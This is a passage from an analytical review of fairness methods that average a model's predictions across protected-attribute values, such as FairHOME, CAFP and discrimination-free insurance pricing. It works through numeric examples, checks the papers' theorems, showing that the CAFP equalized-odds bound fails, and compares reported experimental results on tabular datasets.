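The last two rows agree only because smoking now doubles the cost for both sexes. Adding a constant is simple, but when the insurer has collected too much and must subtract one instead, some customers could end up with a negative price. Changing the weights avoids this because every price remains an average of best-estimate prices.

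With a binary attribute, only one value of P*(man) gives the right total. With more categories there are usually many solutions, and Lindholm and colleagues choose the one closest to the population distribution. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution has the form

P*(a) ∝ P(a) · exp(β ζ(a))

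where ζ(a) is the average price if every customer had attribute value a, and β is the number that makes the total come out right. If population weights collect too little, β is positive, and the more expensive groups get more weight.

These corrections may be small in practice. In the simulated health portfolio, averaging lost about 0.2% of the total, and raising the weight on women from 45.05% to 45.64% recovered it. Lindholm and colleagues also note that insurers often care mainly about the relative prices of policies and set the overall price level separately.

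Averaging also raised approvals among the twelve loan applicants from six to seven. Moving the threshold cannot bring the number back to exactly six, because the two lowest-scoring approved applicants now have the same score. A lender that can fund only six loans needs another way to choose between those two.

The lender can also choose the weights based on which group it believes the original model scores correctly. If it believes that the model scores men accurately and women too low, it can put all the weight on "man" and score everyone as a man. The lender cannot determine from the data alone whether women's scores are 0.08 too low or men's are 0.08 too high.

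### Groups can still pay different amounts

As with the loan applicants, averaging does not remove the part of the gap that comes from x. The table compares women's and men's average premiums in the original smoking example and in the version where 80% of the smokers are women.

| Price | Women, if most smokers are men | Men | Women, if most smokers are women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 110.0 | 180.0 | 140.0 | 150.0 |
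| Unaware | 127.6 | 162.4 | 157.6 | 132.4 |
| Averaged | 130.0 | 160.0 | 160.0 | 130.0 |

When most smokers are men, averaging reduces the gap from 70 to 30 by removing the direct effect of sex, which is 40. The remaining 30 comes from smoking, which has an effect of 100 and is 30 percentage points more common among men.

In the other version, women cost the insurer 10 less than men on average, yet under averaging they pay 30 more, because they pay in full for smoking while sharing the extra cost of insuring men. The gap is also wider than under blinding, which gives smokers a discount because they are probably women. Someone who wants equal premiums for men and women would prefer the blinded model here. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their definition treats the sexes symmetrically and does not try to correct historical or current injustice.

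*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) describes an insurer whose customers have two permitted features, x₁ and x₂. The expected cost is x₁, and the protected attribute has no effect on costs once x₁ and x₂ are known. The best-estimate, unaware and averaged prices therefore all equal x₁. But the attribute has a correlation of 0.1 with x₁ and 0.9 with x₂, and the price violates statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Predictive parity requires that, among people with the same prediction, outcomes have the same distribution in every group.

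To achieve statistical parity, this insurer would have to charge everyone the same premium, while a competitor whose customers showed no correlation between x₁ and the attribute could still use x₁. Lindholm and colleagues consider such a rule impractical, and they question whether the group measures suit insurance at all. The failure of predictive parity is less relevant to classifiers, because it arises from x₂ changing the spread of costs without changing the mean. With a yes-or-no outcome, the mean determines the whole distribution, so predictive parity would hold in an example like this.

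The fairness of the remaining gap depends on whether the decision-maker is entitled to use x. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Women were admitted less often than men, but they had applied to departments with lower admission rates, and the process was judged legal. Averaging suits cases like this, where the gap has an accepted explanation. It is a poor choice for someone who regards x itself as the product of discrimination.

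The same trade-off appears in their experiments with logistic regression. On synthetic data, the mixture produced a smaller statistical parity difference than blinding. On three real datasets, on criminal reoffending, credit risk and income, most of the rival methods produced smaller differences than the mixture, but they were significantly less accurate and either depended on the protected attribute or changed the influence of features correlated with it. The reoffending comparison is somewhat artificial because Grabowicz and colleagues exaggerated the racial bias in the data by removing 500 African-American defendants who did not reoffend.

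### Combinations that the data lack

To compute the averaged price for smokers, the insurer needs a cost for smoking women, who make up only 5 of its 100 customers. Their cost gets half the weight in the averaged price but only a fifth in the unaware price. If the model overestimates it by 40, every smoker pays 20 too much under averaging and 8 too much under blinding. A stronger link between x and the attribute makes blinding more misleading, but it also makes some combinations rarer, so the model's estimates for them are less reliable.

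Some combinations of features and protected attribute do not exist. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that records education and has customers with a "girls college degree". No man has one, so there is no data on what such a man would cost to insure. The insurer can solve this by putting all the weight on "woman", but if other customers have a "boys college degree", no fixed weights will work for everyone. The insurer must then drop the feature or extrapolate, for instance by assuming that the percentage difference in cost between men and women is the same at every college, which it cannot check. Lindholm and colleagues prove that a price free of indirect discrimination exists if some distribution makes x and the attribute independent and gives no probability to combinations that never occur.

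A trained model's output doesn't reveal this problem, because the model returns a number for any input in the right format. FairHOME uses only combinations of protected attributes found in the training data, but that rule doesn't exclude a man with a degree from a girls' college. The data includes men, and the rule doesn't check whether any of them have such a degree.

Averaging also cannot fix a model that predicts badly for a whole group. In *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues say their method does not address errors caused by a group being underrepresented in the data. They focus instead on training a model when the insurer knows the protected attribute for only some of its customers.

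### Should each risk group pay its own costs?

In the first smoking example, smokers cost 232 on average but pay 220 under averaging, while non-smokers cost 116 and pay 120, so non-smokers subsidize smokers. A competitor that used blinded prices could attract the non-smokers by charging them 116, leaving the first insurer with more of the smokers it undercharges. Insurers call this adverse selection, and Lindholm and colleagues list it among the possible side effects that need further research.

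Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, rule out these subsidies from the start. They look for a probability distribution, used only for pricing, that meets two conditions. Small changes in the protected attribute must not affect the price, and the expected cost of customers with features x must be the same as in the real world. They choose the qualifying distribution closest to the real one, again by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

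This differs from the averaged price. If the insurer charges the expected cost, the second condition fixes the price at μ(x), which is the unaware price. In the example, smokers would pay 232 and non-smokers 116, and women who smoke would again pay extra because most smokers are men. Lindholm and colleagues would call that indirect discrimination. The two approaches conflict because the insurer cannot charge 100 for smoking and also charge smokers and non-smokers exactly what each group costs.

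The new method can change prices when the insurer charges more than the expected cost to cover the risk of large losses. Miao and Pesenti allow for this with a family of pricing rules that give different weights to small and large losses. One of these rules, expected shortfall, averages only the worst outcomes. Two groups with the same expected cost can have different worst outcomes, so the premium can depend on the protected attribute even when the expected cost does not.

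Miao and Pesenti's definition is easiest to apply to a continuous attribute such as age, where a 1% change makes sense. For sex or ethnicity, they assign a number to each category, which they admit is often arbitrary, and then smooth the numbers into a continuous variable. With several protected attributes, there may be no distribution that meets all the conditions. In that case, they find a separate distribution for each attribute and merge them into a compromise that preserves the expected cost at each x, a step that averaging over combinations of attribute values doesn't need.

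## What does averaging guarantee, and which proofs hold?

The theorems of Grabowicz et al. and Lindholm et al. describe how an averaged model uses a person's other features, but they don't limit the gap that remains between groups. Arévalo and Oliva make stronger claims about CAFP, including that it limits both this gap and how much the scores reveal about the protected attribute.

The direct dependence at x is δ(x) = f(x,1) − f(x,0). The mutual information between a score S and the attribute A, written I(S;A), measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when they are independent.

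| Claim about the averaged score f̂ | Formula | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each score moves by half the direct dependence | \|f(x,a) − f̂(x)\| = ½ \|δ(x)\| | yes |
| The averaged score is independent of A if x is | I(f̂;A) = 0 if x and A are independent | yes, but real data rarely meet the condition |
| The remaining equalized odds difference is at most half the mean direct dependence | ≤ ½ max over y of E[\|δ(x)\| given Y = y] | no |
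| Averaging never makes the score more informative about A | I(f̂;A) ≤ I(f;A) | no |

### How far the scores move

The first claim takes one line to prove. For a woman,

f̂(x) − f(x,0) = ½ [f(x,0) + f(x,1)] − f(x,0) = ½ δ(x)

and a man's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the model ignores sex, no score changes. The result depends on equal weights. If the operator gives "man" a weight of w, women's scores move by wδ(x) and men's by (1 − w)δ(x).

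Arévalo and Oliva take this as assurance that CAFP will not reduce accuracy by an arbitrarily large amount. That is reasonable for scores but less so for decisions, because a tiny change in score can change the decision for anyone close to the threshold. If f(x,a) is the true probability of repayment, averaging raises the mean squared error of the scores by exactly a quarter of the mean of δ(x)². For the loan applicants, with δ = 0.08, the increase would be only 0.0016. If the original model is wrong about one group, averaging can instead reduce the error.

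The loss is much larger when the protected attribute has a large effect. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, simulated health insurance claims in which women aged 20 to 40 cost 30 more than men of the same age, and other women cost 10 more. The mean squared error was 100 for the best-estimate price, all of it from chance, and 217.66 for the averaged price. A quarter of the mean squared direct dependence, about 117.7, accounts for the increase. The blinded price had a somewhat lower error than the averaged price, 197.20, because age can still serve as a proxy for a customer's sex.

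### When the other features are independent of the attribute

The averaged score is a function of x alone, so if x is independent of sex, the averaged score is too. Men and women then have the same distribution of averaged scores, and their approval rates match at every threshold. Arévalo and Oliva derive this result, statistical parity, as a corollary. They also assume that the two groups are the same size, but the proof doesn't need this assumption.

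Any rule that uses only x, including a blinded model, has the same property under the same condition, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer averaging to blinding.

Arévalo and Oliva call the independence assumption mild, but they acknowledge that features correlate with the protected attribute in all three of their datasets. The assumption also requires x as a whole to be independent of sex, which is stricter than requiring each feature to be independent of sex on its own.

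Some features reveal the protected attribute almost completely. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) leaves marital status out of the Adult data because its values trivially predict sex, but keeps it in a dataset on credit-card default. Insurers can't easily make the other features independent of the protected attribute either. Lindholm and colleagues think this may be feasible for property insurance, but in commercial accident insurance men and women tend to hold different jobs, and the insurer has to take the job into account when setting prices.

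There is also some evidence from actual premiums. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* describes a test for proxy discrimination that used Illinois premiums by postcode from 34 insurers. The test found no proxy discrimination with the usual formula for standard errors, but a statistically significant effect at all 34 insurers with a corrected formula. A proxy effect can arise only if the features carry information about the protected attribute. However, the data were neighbourhood averages with inferred demographics, and Associate Professor Huang, who presented the result, stressed that it was meant as an illustration.

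Without independence, averaging still guarantees that the score reveals no more about the attribute than x does, because the operator computes the score from x. But x may reveal a lot about the attribute if it includes marital status, as it does in the Adult data.

Even full independence does not guarantee equalized odds, as Lindholm and colleagues point out. Suppose half the women and half the men have a long credit history. Among men, 80% of those with a long history would repay, as would 20% of those without one. Among women, 50% would repay whether or not they have a long history. A lender that approves everyone with a long history and no one else approves half of each sex. But it approves 80% of the men who would repay and only 50% of the women who would.

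### The equalized odds bound

Arévalo and Oliva claim that the equalized odds difference after averaging is at most half the mean direct dependence, calculated separately for people who would repay and people who would default, whichever is larger. To test this, take a model that ignores sex and scores homeowners at 0.9 and everyone else at 0.3. Suppose that 80% of the men who would repay own a home, but only 20% of the women who would repay. The mean scores of these two groups are

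men: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

women: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The gap is 0.36. Since the model's predictions don't depend on sex, δ(x) is zero for everyone, so the bound is zero and averaging leaves the gap at 0.36.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Arévalo and Oliva begin by splitting the gap into two parts, which is correct. Among people who would repay, the gap is at most

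½ |E[f(x,0) for men] − E[f(x,0) for women]| + ½ |E[f(x,1) for men] − E[f(x,1) for women]|

Each part of the expression compares men with women after entering the same sex for all of them. In the example, both differences are 0.36, so the expression equals 0.36, the true gap. The proof then replaces this expression with ½ E|f(x,0) − f(x,1)|, which compares the predictions for the same person with each sex entered. This quantity can be zero however large the difference between men and women is.

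The bound's value doesn't depend on who is a man and who is a woman, because the calculation enters both sexes for everyone. This also shows that the bound cannot be right. If we relabelled the same people so that all the homeowners were men, the gap would grow to 0.60 and the bound would still be zero.

A correct relationship is easy to derive. Let G be the men's mean score minus the women's under the original model, and let m₁ and m₀ be the mean of δ(x) among men and among women. Averaging lowers the men's mean by ½m₁ and raises the women's by ½m₀, so

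gap after averaging = G − ½ (m₁ + m₀)

The same formula holds among people who would repay and among people who would default. The mean direct dependence therefore determines how much the gap changes, but it doesn't limit the size of the gap that remains. The gap falls by 0.08 for the twelve loan applicants and not at all in the homeowner example.

A price or score can ignore the protected attribute completely and still violate equalized odds, as in the insurance example from Lindholm and colleagues. Removing a gap that comes through x takes a different kind of method. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) study methods whose guarantees refer to causal counterfactuals.

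### Averaging can widen a gap

The formula for the gap in mean scores suggests that averaging can widen it, although Arévalo and Oliva also write that CAFP "cannot introduce new fairness violations" and can only reduce existing disparities. Averaging narrows the gap only if the direct dependence favours the group with the higher mean score and is less than twice the size of the gap. If the dependence favours the other group, removing it widens the gap.

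Suppose x = 1 for people with a long employment record, which 80% of men and 20% of women have, and the model is

f(x,a) = 0.5 + 0.3x − 0.18a

It adds 0.30 for a long record and subtracts 0.18 for being a man.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a long record | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Score without one | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Mean score before averaging | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Averaged score with a long record | 0.71 | 0.71 |
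| Averaged score without one | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Mean score after averaging | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Averaging turns a gap of zero into one of 0.18 because it removes the original model's use of sex, which exactly offset the advantage that men get from their employment records. If the percentages refer only to people who would repay, the example also contradicts the abstract of the CAFP paper. Unlike the theorem, the abstract states that averaging reduces the equalized odds gap by at least half the mean direct dependence.

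A model could acquire such an offset in at least two ways. Its developers may have trained it to produce equal average scores, in which case it may have learned to use sex to compensate for the proxies. Or employment records may be misleading for one group. If many women have short records because they raised children, and they repay more reliably than men with equally short records, a model that receives the applicant's sex as an input can learn this. Someone who regards any use of sex as discrimination will still want to remove the offset, but they should expect the gap to grow.

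Averaging can also reverse or widen the price gap between groups. In the simulated health portfolio from *What is fair?*, women pay about 12.5 more than men on average at best-estimate prices. At averaged prices, they pay about 6.8 less, because they are 10 years younger on average and costs rise with age. Lindholm and colleagues varied the age difference between the sexes and found that, when age and sex were highly correlated, averaged prices differed more between the sexes than either best-estimate or blinded prices did.

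The employment example doesn't refute the claim about mutual information, so that claim needs a separate test. In the example, averaging widens the gap in mean scores but lowers the mutual information between score and sex. Before averaging, each of the four scores belongs to only one sex, so someone who scores 0.62 must be a man. With equal numbers of men and women, the mutual information is 1 bit before averaging and 0.28 bits after.

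A different model breaks the claim. Suppose applicants' credit records are poor, fair or good.

| Credit record | Share of women | Share of men | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fair | 30% | 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Good | 20% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A man needs a better credit record than a woman to get the same score from the model, and half of each sex scores 0.7. The mutual information between the original score and sex is zero. The averaged score reveals an applicant's credit record, and because men have better records, it also gives about 0.1 bits of information about sex.

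Arévalo and Oliva don't prove this inequality. They argue that averaging suppresses information "by construction", since it removes the explicit use of the attribute. The rule that processing a variable can never add information to it doesn't apply here, because computing the averaged score requires x, not just the original score.

Lindholm and colleagues constructed an insurance price with the same property to show that a price can satisfy all three group criteria and still discriminate directly. Their price is ρ(X − D), where X is a permitted feature, D is a continuous protected attribute with mean zero, and ρ is a constant. X and D are positively correlated, and subtracting D removes exactly the part of X that depends on D, so the price is independent of D. Averaging over D leaves ρX, which has a correlation of 0.71 with D.

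They also describe a case in which blinding achieves statistical parity and averaging does not. Two permitted features, X₁ and X₂, are equally correlated with D, and the best-estimate price is 2X₁ − 3D. The blinded price is X₁ − X₂, in which the two correlations with D cancel. The averaged price is 2X₁, which has a correlation of 0.50 with D. Lindholm and colleagues nevertheless consider the blinded price discriminatory, because it uses X₁ and X₂ to infer D.

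### From scores to decisions

So far, the gaps have been differences in mean scores, but a lender acts on decisions, and equalized odds difference is a measure of decisions. Equal mean scores don't guarantee equal approval rates, because a score can take any value between 0 and 1, and its mean doesn't determine how many people are above a threshold. Arévalo and Oliva write that the two are equivalent because the outcome is either 0 or 1. That is true of the decision, whose mean is the approval rate, but not of the score.

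The employment example shows how much the threshold matters. The table gives the share of each sex that the lender approves.

| Threshold | Women, before averaging | Men, before | Women, after averaging | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.65 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

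Before averaging, men and women have the same mean score, but their approval rates differ at thresholds of 0.35, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75. At 0.55, averaging changes no decisions. At 0.65, it turns a 20-percentage-point gap favouring women into a 60-point gap favouring men. At 0.35 and 0.75, it eliminates the gap.

The gap in mean scores is the average of the gap in approval rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with gaps in opposite directions cancelling. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, prove the related result that the gap in mean scores is never larger than the average size of the approval gap. They add that the approval gap must equal the gap in mean scores at some threshold, but this requires the approval gap to vary continuously with the threshold. In the table, the approval gap after averaging is always 0 or 60 points, never 18.

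Han and colleagues also found the problem in a neural network they trained on US census data about employment, with a penalty for differences in mean score between men and women. The means became almost equal, but the distributions of scores still differed, so the approval gap depended on the threshold. They propose measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions instead, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the employment example, averaging increases this area from 0.144 to 0.18.

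*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) draws the same distinction, calling equal distributions "strong" demographic parity and equal means "weak". The strong form implies the weak one, but not the reverse. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example of scores that satisfy parity at a threshold of 0.49 but violate it at 0.55. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) explains that parity holds at every threshold only if the groups have identical score distributions. Equalized odds at every threshold requires the groups to have identical score distributions among people with the same outcome.

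### Using the bound as a certificate

Arévalo and Oliva recommend using their equalized odds bound in practice. They provide an algorithm that computes it from a labelled dataset and suggest that a practitioner can certify that the averaged model complies if the result is below a regulatory limit. For the twelve loan applicants, the algorithm returns a bound of 0.04, half of the 0.08 that sex adds to every score. After averaging, the lender approves three of the four women who would repay and three of the four men who would. Of the applicants who would default, it approves one of the two men and neither of the two women. The actual equalized odds difference is 0.50, the same as before averaging.

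Even with a corrected proof, the certificate would be unsafe to rely on, because it limits only the gap in mean scores, and groups with similar mean scores can still receive very different decisions. For example, if every man scored 0.505 and every woman 0.495, the mean scores would differ by only 0.01, but a lender that approves scores above 0.5 would approve all the men and none of the women.

The certificate also gives a perfect result of zero to every blinded model, including one that has learned to use zip code in place of race. Arévalo and Oliva suggest comparing models by this number to find those that will have smaller gaps after averaging. A bank that did so would favour models that ignore the protected attribute, even if they rely heavily on proxies for it.

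An auditor can instead measure the gap directly by averaging the scores, applying the lender's actual threshold and comparing the two groups' true-positive and false-positive rates. The algorithm's input dataset already contains the data needed for this, namely each person's features, protected attribute and outcome. Mean direct dependence is still worth reporting, with its sign, because it gives the exact change in the mean-score gap.

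## How far do disparities fall in experiments on tabular data?

The proofs show that the flip rate is zero, but not how much the gap between groups will shrink. Chen and colleagues measured this for FairHOME on intersectional subgroups, and Arévalo and Oliva measured it for CAFP with one protected attribute at a time. Both teams used public datasets in which each row describes one person.

### FairHOME on six datasets

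| Dataset | People | Protected attributes | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,843 | sex, race | income above $50,000 |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | sex, race, age | whether a criminal defendant will reoffend |
| Default | 30,000 | sex, age | whether a customer will default on a payment |
| German | 1,000 | sex, age | good or bad credit risk |
| Mep15 | 15,830 | sex, race | use of healthcare, from a 2015 survey |
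| Mep16 | 15,675 | sex, race | use of healthcare, from a 2016 survey |

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network with five hidden layers on each dataset. Each pairing of dataset and model was one task, for 24 in total, and they repeated every experiment 20 times. They measured the worst-case and average-case gaps between subgroups in statistical parity, average odds and equal opportunity. These six measures across 24 tasks give 144 combinations, and FairHOME narrowed the gap in 139 of them. The table gives the averages over the 24 tasks.

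| Measure | Original models | With FairHOME | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case parity gap | 0.195 | 0.116 | −40.7% |
| Worst-case average odds gap | 0.178 | 0.094 | −47.2% |
| Worst-case equal opportunity gap | 0.200 | 0.104 | −47.8% |
| Average-case parity gap | 0.073 | 0.042 | −42.2% |
| Average-case average odds gap | 0.065 | 0.031 | −51.8% |
| Average-case equal opportunity gap | 0.077 | 0.034 | −55.3% |
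| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.791 | −0.4% |
| Recall | 0.657 | 0.648 | −1.3% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.383 | 0.373 | −2.7% |

Recall is the share of each outcome that the model correctly identifies, averaged over the two outcomes. The Matthews correlation measures how well predictions match outcomes and, unlike accuracy, isn't high merely because one outcome is common. It falls more than accuracy does, especially on some tasks. For logistic regression on Adult, accuracy falls from 0.821 to 0.812 and the Matthews correlation from 0.450 to 0.413.

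*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) compared methods that correct for one protected attribute with methods that correct for several. The loss of accuracy was about the same, but the effect on precision was about five times as large with several attributes, and the effect on recall about eight times as large, which is a reason to check more than accuracy. Correcting for one attribute also widened the gaps for the others in 57.5% of cases on average. FairHOME seems to avoid this problem. When Chen and colleagues measured the gaps for each attribute separately, FairHOME significantly reduced them in 120 of 156 cases and widened them in three.

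### Comparison with seven other methods

The next table shows how much each rival method reduced the gaps, averaged over the six measures. FairHOME's average reduction was 47.5%. A win means that FairHOME's gap was smaller by a statistically significant margin over the 20 runs, and a tie means that the difference was not significant.

| Method | How it works | Average reduction | FairHOME's wins, ties and losses |
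|---|---|---|---|
| FairMask | replaces the protected attribute with a prediction of it | 38% | 65, 79, 0 |
| MAAT | averages fairness models with a performance model | 32% | 75, 51, 18 |
| GRY | trains the model in a game against an "auditor" | 32% | 74, 51, 19 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | changes some decisions to equalize error rates | 23% | 104, 39, 1 |
| FairSMOTE | generates training records for smaller subgroups | 20% | 88, 43, 13 |
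| Reweighting | gives some training records more weight | 17% | 95, 39, 10 |
| Adversarial debiasing | penalizes predictions that reveal the protected attribute | gaps 21% wider | 127, 13, 4 |

FairMask never beats FairHOME, but it ties in more than half of the comparisons. The ties are unsurprising because both methods stop the recorded attribute from affecting the decision. Adversarial debiasing produced wider gaps than doing nothing, which suggests it was badly tuned or unsuited to these tasks.

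A method can always shrink the gap between groups by making worse predictions. A lender that approves everyone, for example, has no gap. To check that FairHOME does better than this, Chen and colleagues used Fairea, a benchmark that Max Hort and other researchers had developed. Fairea takes the original model's predictions and replaces a growing share of them with the most common outcome in the dataset. Each replacement narrows the gap and usually lowers accuracy, which gives a baseline for judging other methods.

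Suppose a model has 84% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.20, and 76% of people have the more common outcome. Replacing a random half of the predictions with that outcome gives an accuracy of about 80% and a gap of about 0.10. A method that reaches the same gap beats this baseline only if its accuracy is above about 80%. Fairea also counts the cases where a method improves both fairness and accuracy, and those where it worsens both.

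FairHOME either improved both accuracy and fairness or beat a baseline that discards predictions at random in 87.7% of 14,400 cases, compared with 34.4% to 81.0% for the other methods. It made both accuracy and fairness worse in 3.8% of cases, compared with 6.4% to 29.2% for the others. This is good evidence that FairHOME doesn't simply sacrifice accuracy for fairness, although any reasonable method should beat this baseline.

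### Which copies and which rule?

The choice of combination rule made almost no difference. Majority voting reduced the gaps by 47.5% on average and beat the Fairea baseline in 87.7% of cases, compared with 46.6% and 86.8% for averaging, and 47.4% and 86.6% for weighted averaging.

The choice of altered copies mattered more. Chen and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, their only dataset with three protected attributes. Copies that changed one attribute reduced the gaps by about 30%, copies that changed two or three by about 46%, and all the copies together by about 47%. They conclude that changing several attributes at once helps more than changing one, and that combining both kinds of copy works best.

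Simple arithmetic predicts this order. Suppose each attribute has two values, the effects of the attributes add up, and the operator averages the scores.

| Versions included | Versions with the person's own sex | Direct effect of sex that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original and three single changes | 3 of 4 | half |
| Original and four multiple changes | 2 of 5 | one fifth, in the opposite direction |
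| All eight | 4 of 8 | none |

The single-change copies do worse because most of the versions still have the person's real sex, race or age. Chen and colleagues used votes for this test, so the arithmetic applies only roughly, but it is still a good reason to include every combination.

### Large reductions on some datasets, none on others

The averages combine very different results and give more weight to datasets that had large gaps to begin with. COMPAS accounts for four of the 24 tasks but about 44% of the total reduction in the worst-case parity gap. The table shows worst-case gaps before and after FairHOME.

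| Dataset | Parity gap, logistic regression | Average odds gap, logistic regression | Parity gap, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.196 → 0.101 | 0.203 → 0.038 | 0.213 → 0.126 |
| COMPAS | 0.507 → 0.271 | 0.478 → 0.255 | 0.397 → 0.235 |
| Default | 0.074 → 0.059 | 0.069 → 0.055 | 0.083 → 0.084 |
| German | 0.273 → 0.150 | 0.226 → 0.142 | 0.201 → 0.116 |
| Mep15 | 0.095 → 0.059 | 0.104 → 0.050 | 0.077 → 0.064 |
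| Mep16 | 0.100 → 0.042 | 0.108 → 0.031 | 0.066 → 0.047 |

With logistic regression on Adult, the average odds gap falls by about four fifths, but the parity gap falls by only half. Even a perfect model would favour men by 20 points on this dataset, because 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. The equal opportunity gap, which measures only the difference in true-positive rates, also drops from 0.322 to 0.068, which suggests that the fall in the average odds gap is not just a result of errors cancelling out.

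Even after FairHOME is applied, the parity gap on COMPAS is larger than the gap on four of the other five datasets before it is applied. FairHOME has essentially no effect with random forests on the Default dataset.

FairHOME's decisions depend only on x, so the remaining gaps must come from differences in x between the subgroups, or from chance. Averaging over 20 runs doesn't cancel out the effect of chance, because a worst-case gap can't be negative. Suppose a test set contains four subgroups of 75 people, and the model approves 80% of each in the long run. The highest and lowest subgroup approval rates in the test set will still differ by about 0.1 on average. Some of the 0.150 gap that remains on German, which has only 1,000 people, may be this kind of noise.

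### CAFP on three datasets

Arévalo and Oliva tested CAFP on Adult, COMPAS and German, where the protected attributes were sex, race and age, respectively. They used logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Judging by the widths of their confidence intervals, they ran about 100 repetitions. A negative number in the table means the disadvantaged group does worse.

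| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Average odds difference | Parity gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.846 → 0.843 | −0.187 → −0.116 | −0.096 → +0.008 | 38% |
| Adult, random forest | 0.841 → 0.845 | −0.193 → −0.184 | −0.085 → −0.079 | 5% |
| Adult, XGBoost | 0.869 → 0.868 | −0.185 → −0.165 | −0.073 → −0.047 | 11% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.666 → 0.665 | −0.236 → −0.163 | −0.203 → −0.131 | 31% |
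| COMPAS, random forest | 0.662 → 0.655 | −0.183 → −0.134 | −0.149 → −0.101 | 27% |
| COMPAS, XGBoost | 0.662 → 0.656 | −0.182 → −0.141 | −0.150 → −0.110 | 22% |
| German, logistic regression | 0.742 → 0.738 | −0.107 → −0.051 | −0.096 → −0.032 | 53% |
| German, random forest | 0.755 → 0.754 | −0.060 → −0.043 | −0.044 → −0.022 | 28% |
| German, XGBoost | 0.748 → 0.749 | −0.070 → −0.041 | −0.053 → −0.020 | 42% |

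These results don't match the paper's abstract. The abstract reports maximum reductions of 38% in statistical parity difference and 45% in average odds difference, but the largest reductions in the results are 53% and 92%. It also reports accuracy within 0.5 percentage points of the original models, but on COMPAS accuracy falls by 0.6 points for both the random forest and XGBoost.

CAFP improves both fairness measures in all nine settings with little loss of accuracy. Methods that use the person's group can reduce disparities much more. On COMPAS with logistic regression, equalized odds post-processing brings the average odds difference to −0.002 but lowers accuracy by 4.6 points. Reject option classification brings it to +0.012 and lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points. On Adult, however, reject option classification loses 6.3 points of accuracy and overshoots, moving the average odds difference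 from −0.096 to +0.105.

In Arévalo and Oliva's results, reject option classification leaves a smaller parity gap than CAFP in all nine settings, and equalized odds post-processing does so in eight. This contradicts their statement that in most settings CAFP reduces parity gaps about as much as these methods, or more. The one exception, the random forest on Adult, looks like a copying error. The parity figures for equalized odds post-processing there are identical to those for the original model to four decimal places, even though the method changed the accuracy and the average odds difference.

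Another result is mathematically impossible as reported. To show that averaging matters, Arévalo and Oliva also swapped everyone's sex without averaging the predictions, using logistic regression on the Adult dataset.

| Prediction | Statistical parity difference | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real sex, f(x,a) | −0.187 | −0.096 |
| Swapped sex, f(x,1−a) | −0.178 | −0.091 |
| Average of the two | −0.116 | +0.008 |

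In a standard logistic regression, entering "man" moves every score in the same direction. Each person's average lies between their two scores, so the number of women approved under averaging must lie between the numbers approved when they are entered as women and as men. The same applies to the men. The gap under averaging must therefore lie between the other two gaps, but it is −0.116, which is not between −0.187 and −0.178.

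At least one row is wrong or comes from a different setup. The swapped row is the most likely candidate, because Chen and colleagues also found a large reduction for logistic regression on Adult.

### Why the results vary so much

Averaging the predictions removes only the model's direct dependence on the protected attribute, so the share of a gap that disappears roughly estimates how much of the gap came from that dependence. In CAFP's experiments, averaging removed 5% to 53% of the parity gap.

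The type of model affects how much it uses the protected attribute directly. Logistic regression gives sex its own coefficient, which affects every prediction. A decision tree splits on sex only where sex is more useful than the other features. In Adult, those features include "relationship", whose values "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex. A random forest can therefore reproduce most of the difference between men and women while hardly using sex itself.

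This would explain why CAFP barely affects the random forest on Adult. However, FairHOME reduced the worst-case average odds gap of a random forest on the same dataset from 0.175 to 0.044. FairHOME also varies race, which may account for part of the difference. Differences in how the two teams prepared the data may also contribute. The original logistic regression was 82.1% accurate in the FairHOME experiments and 84.6% in the CAFP experiments, which suggests that Chen and colleagues gave their models less information. With fewer proxies, a forest would rely more on sex and race themselves.

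Neither team reports the flip rates of its original models, which would help to settle this. An operator can measure its own model's flip rate with the same queries that the ensemble needs, and will learn more from that than from the average reduction in someone else's experiments.

### The missing baseline

Neither team tested the obvious alternative of deleting the protected attribute and retraining the model. Hort and colleagues list this in their survey as a known baseline called "suppressing". Both teams trained their own models, so they could easily have included it. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) includes this baseline for random forests on both Adult and COMPAS.

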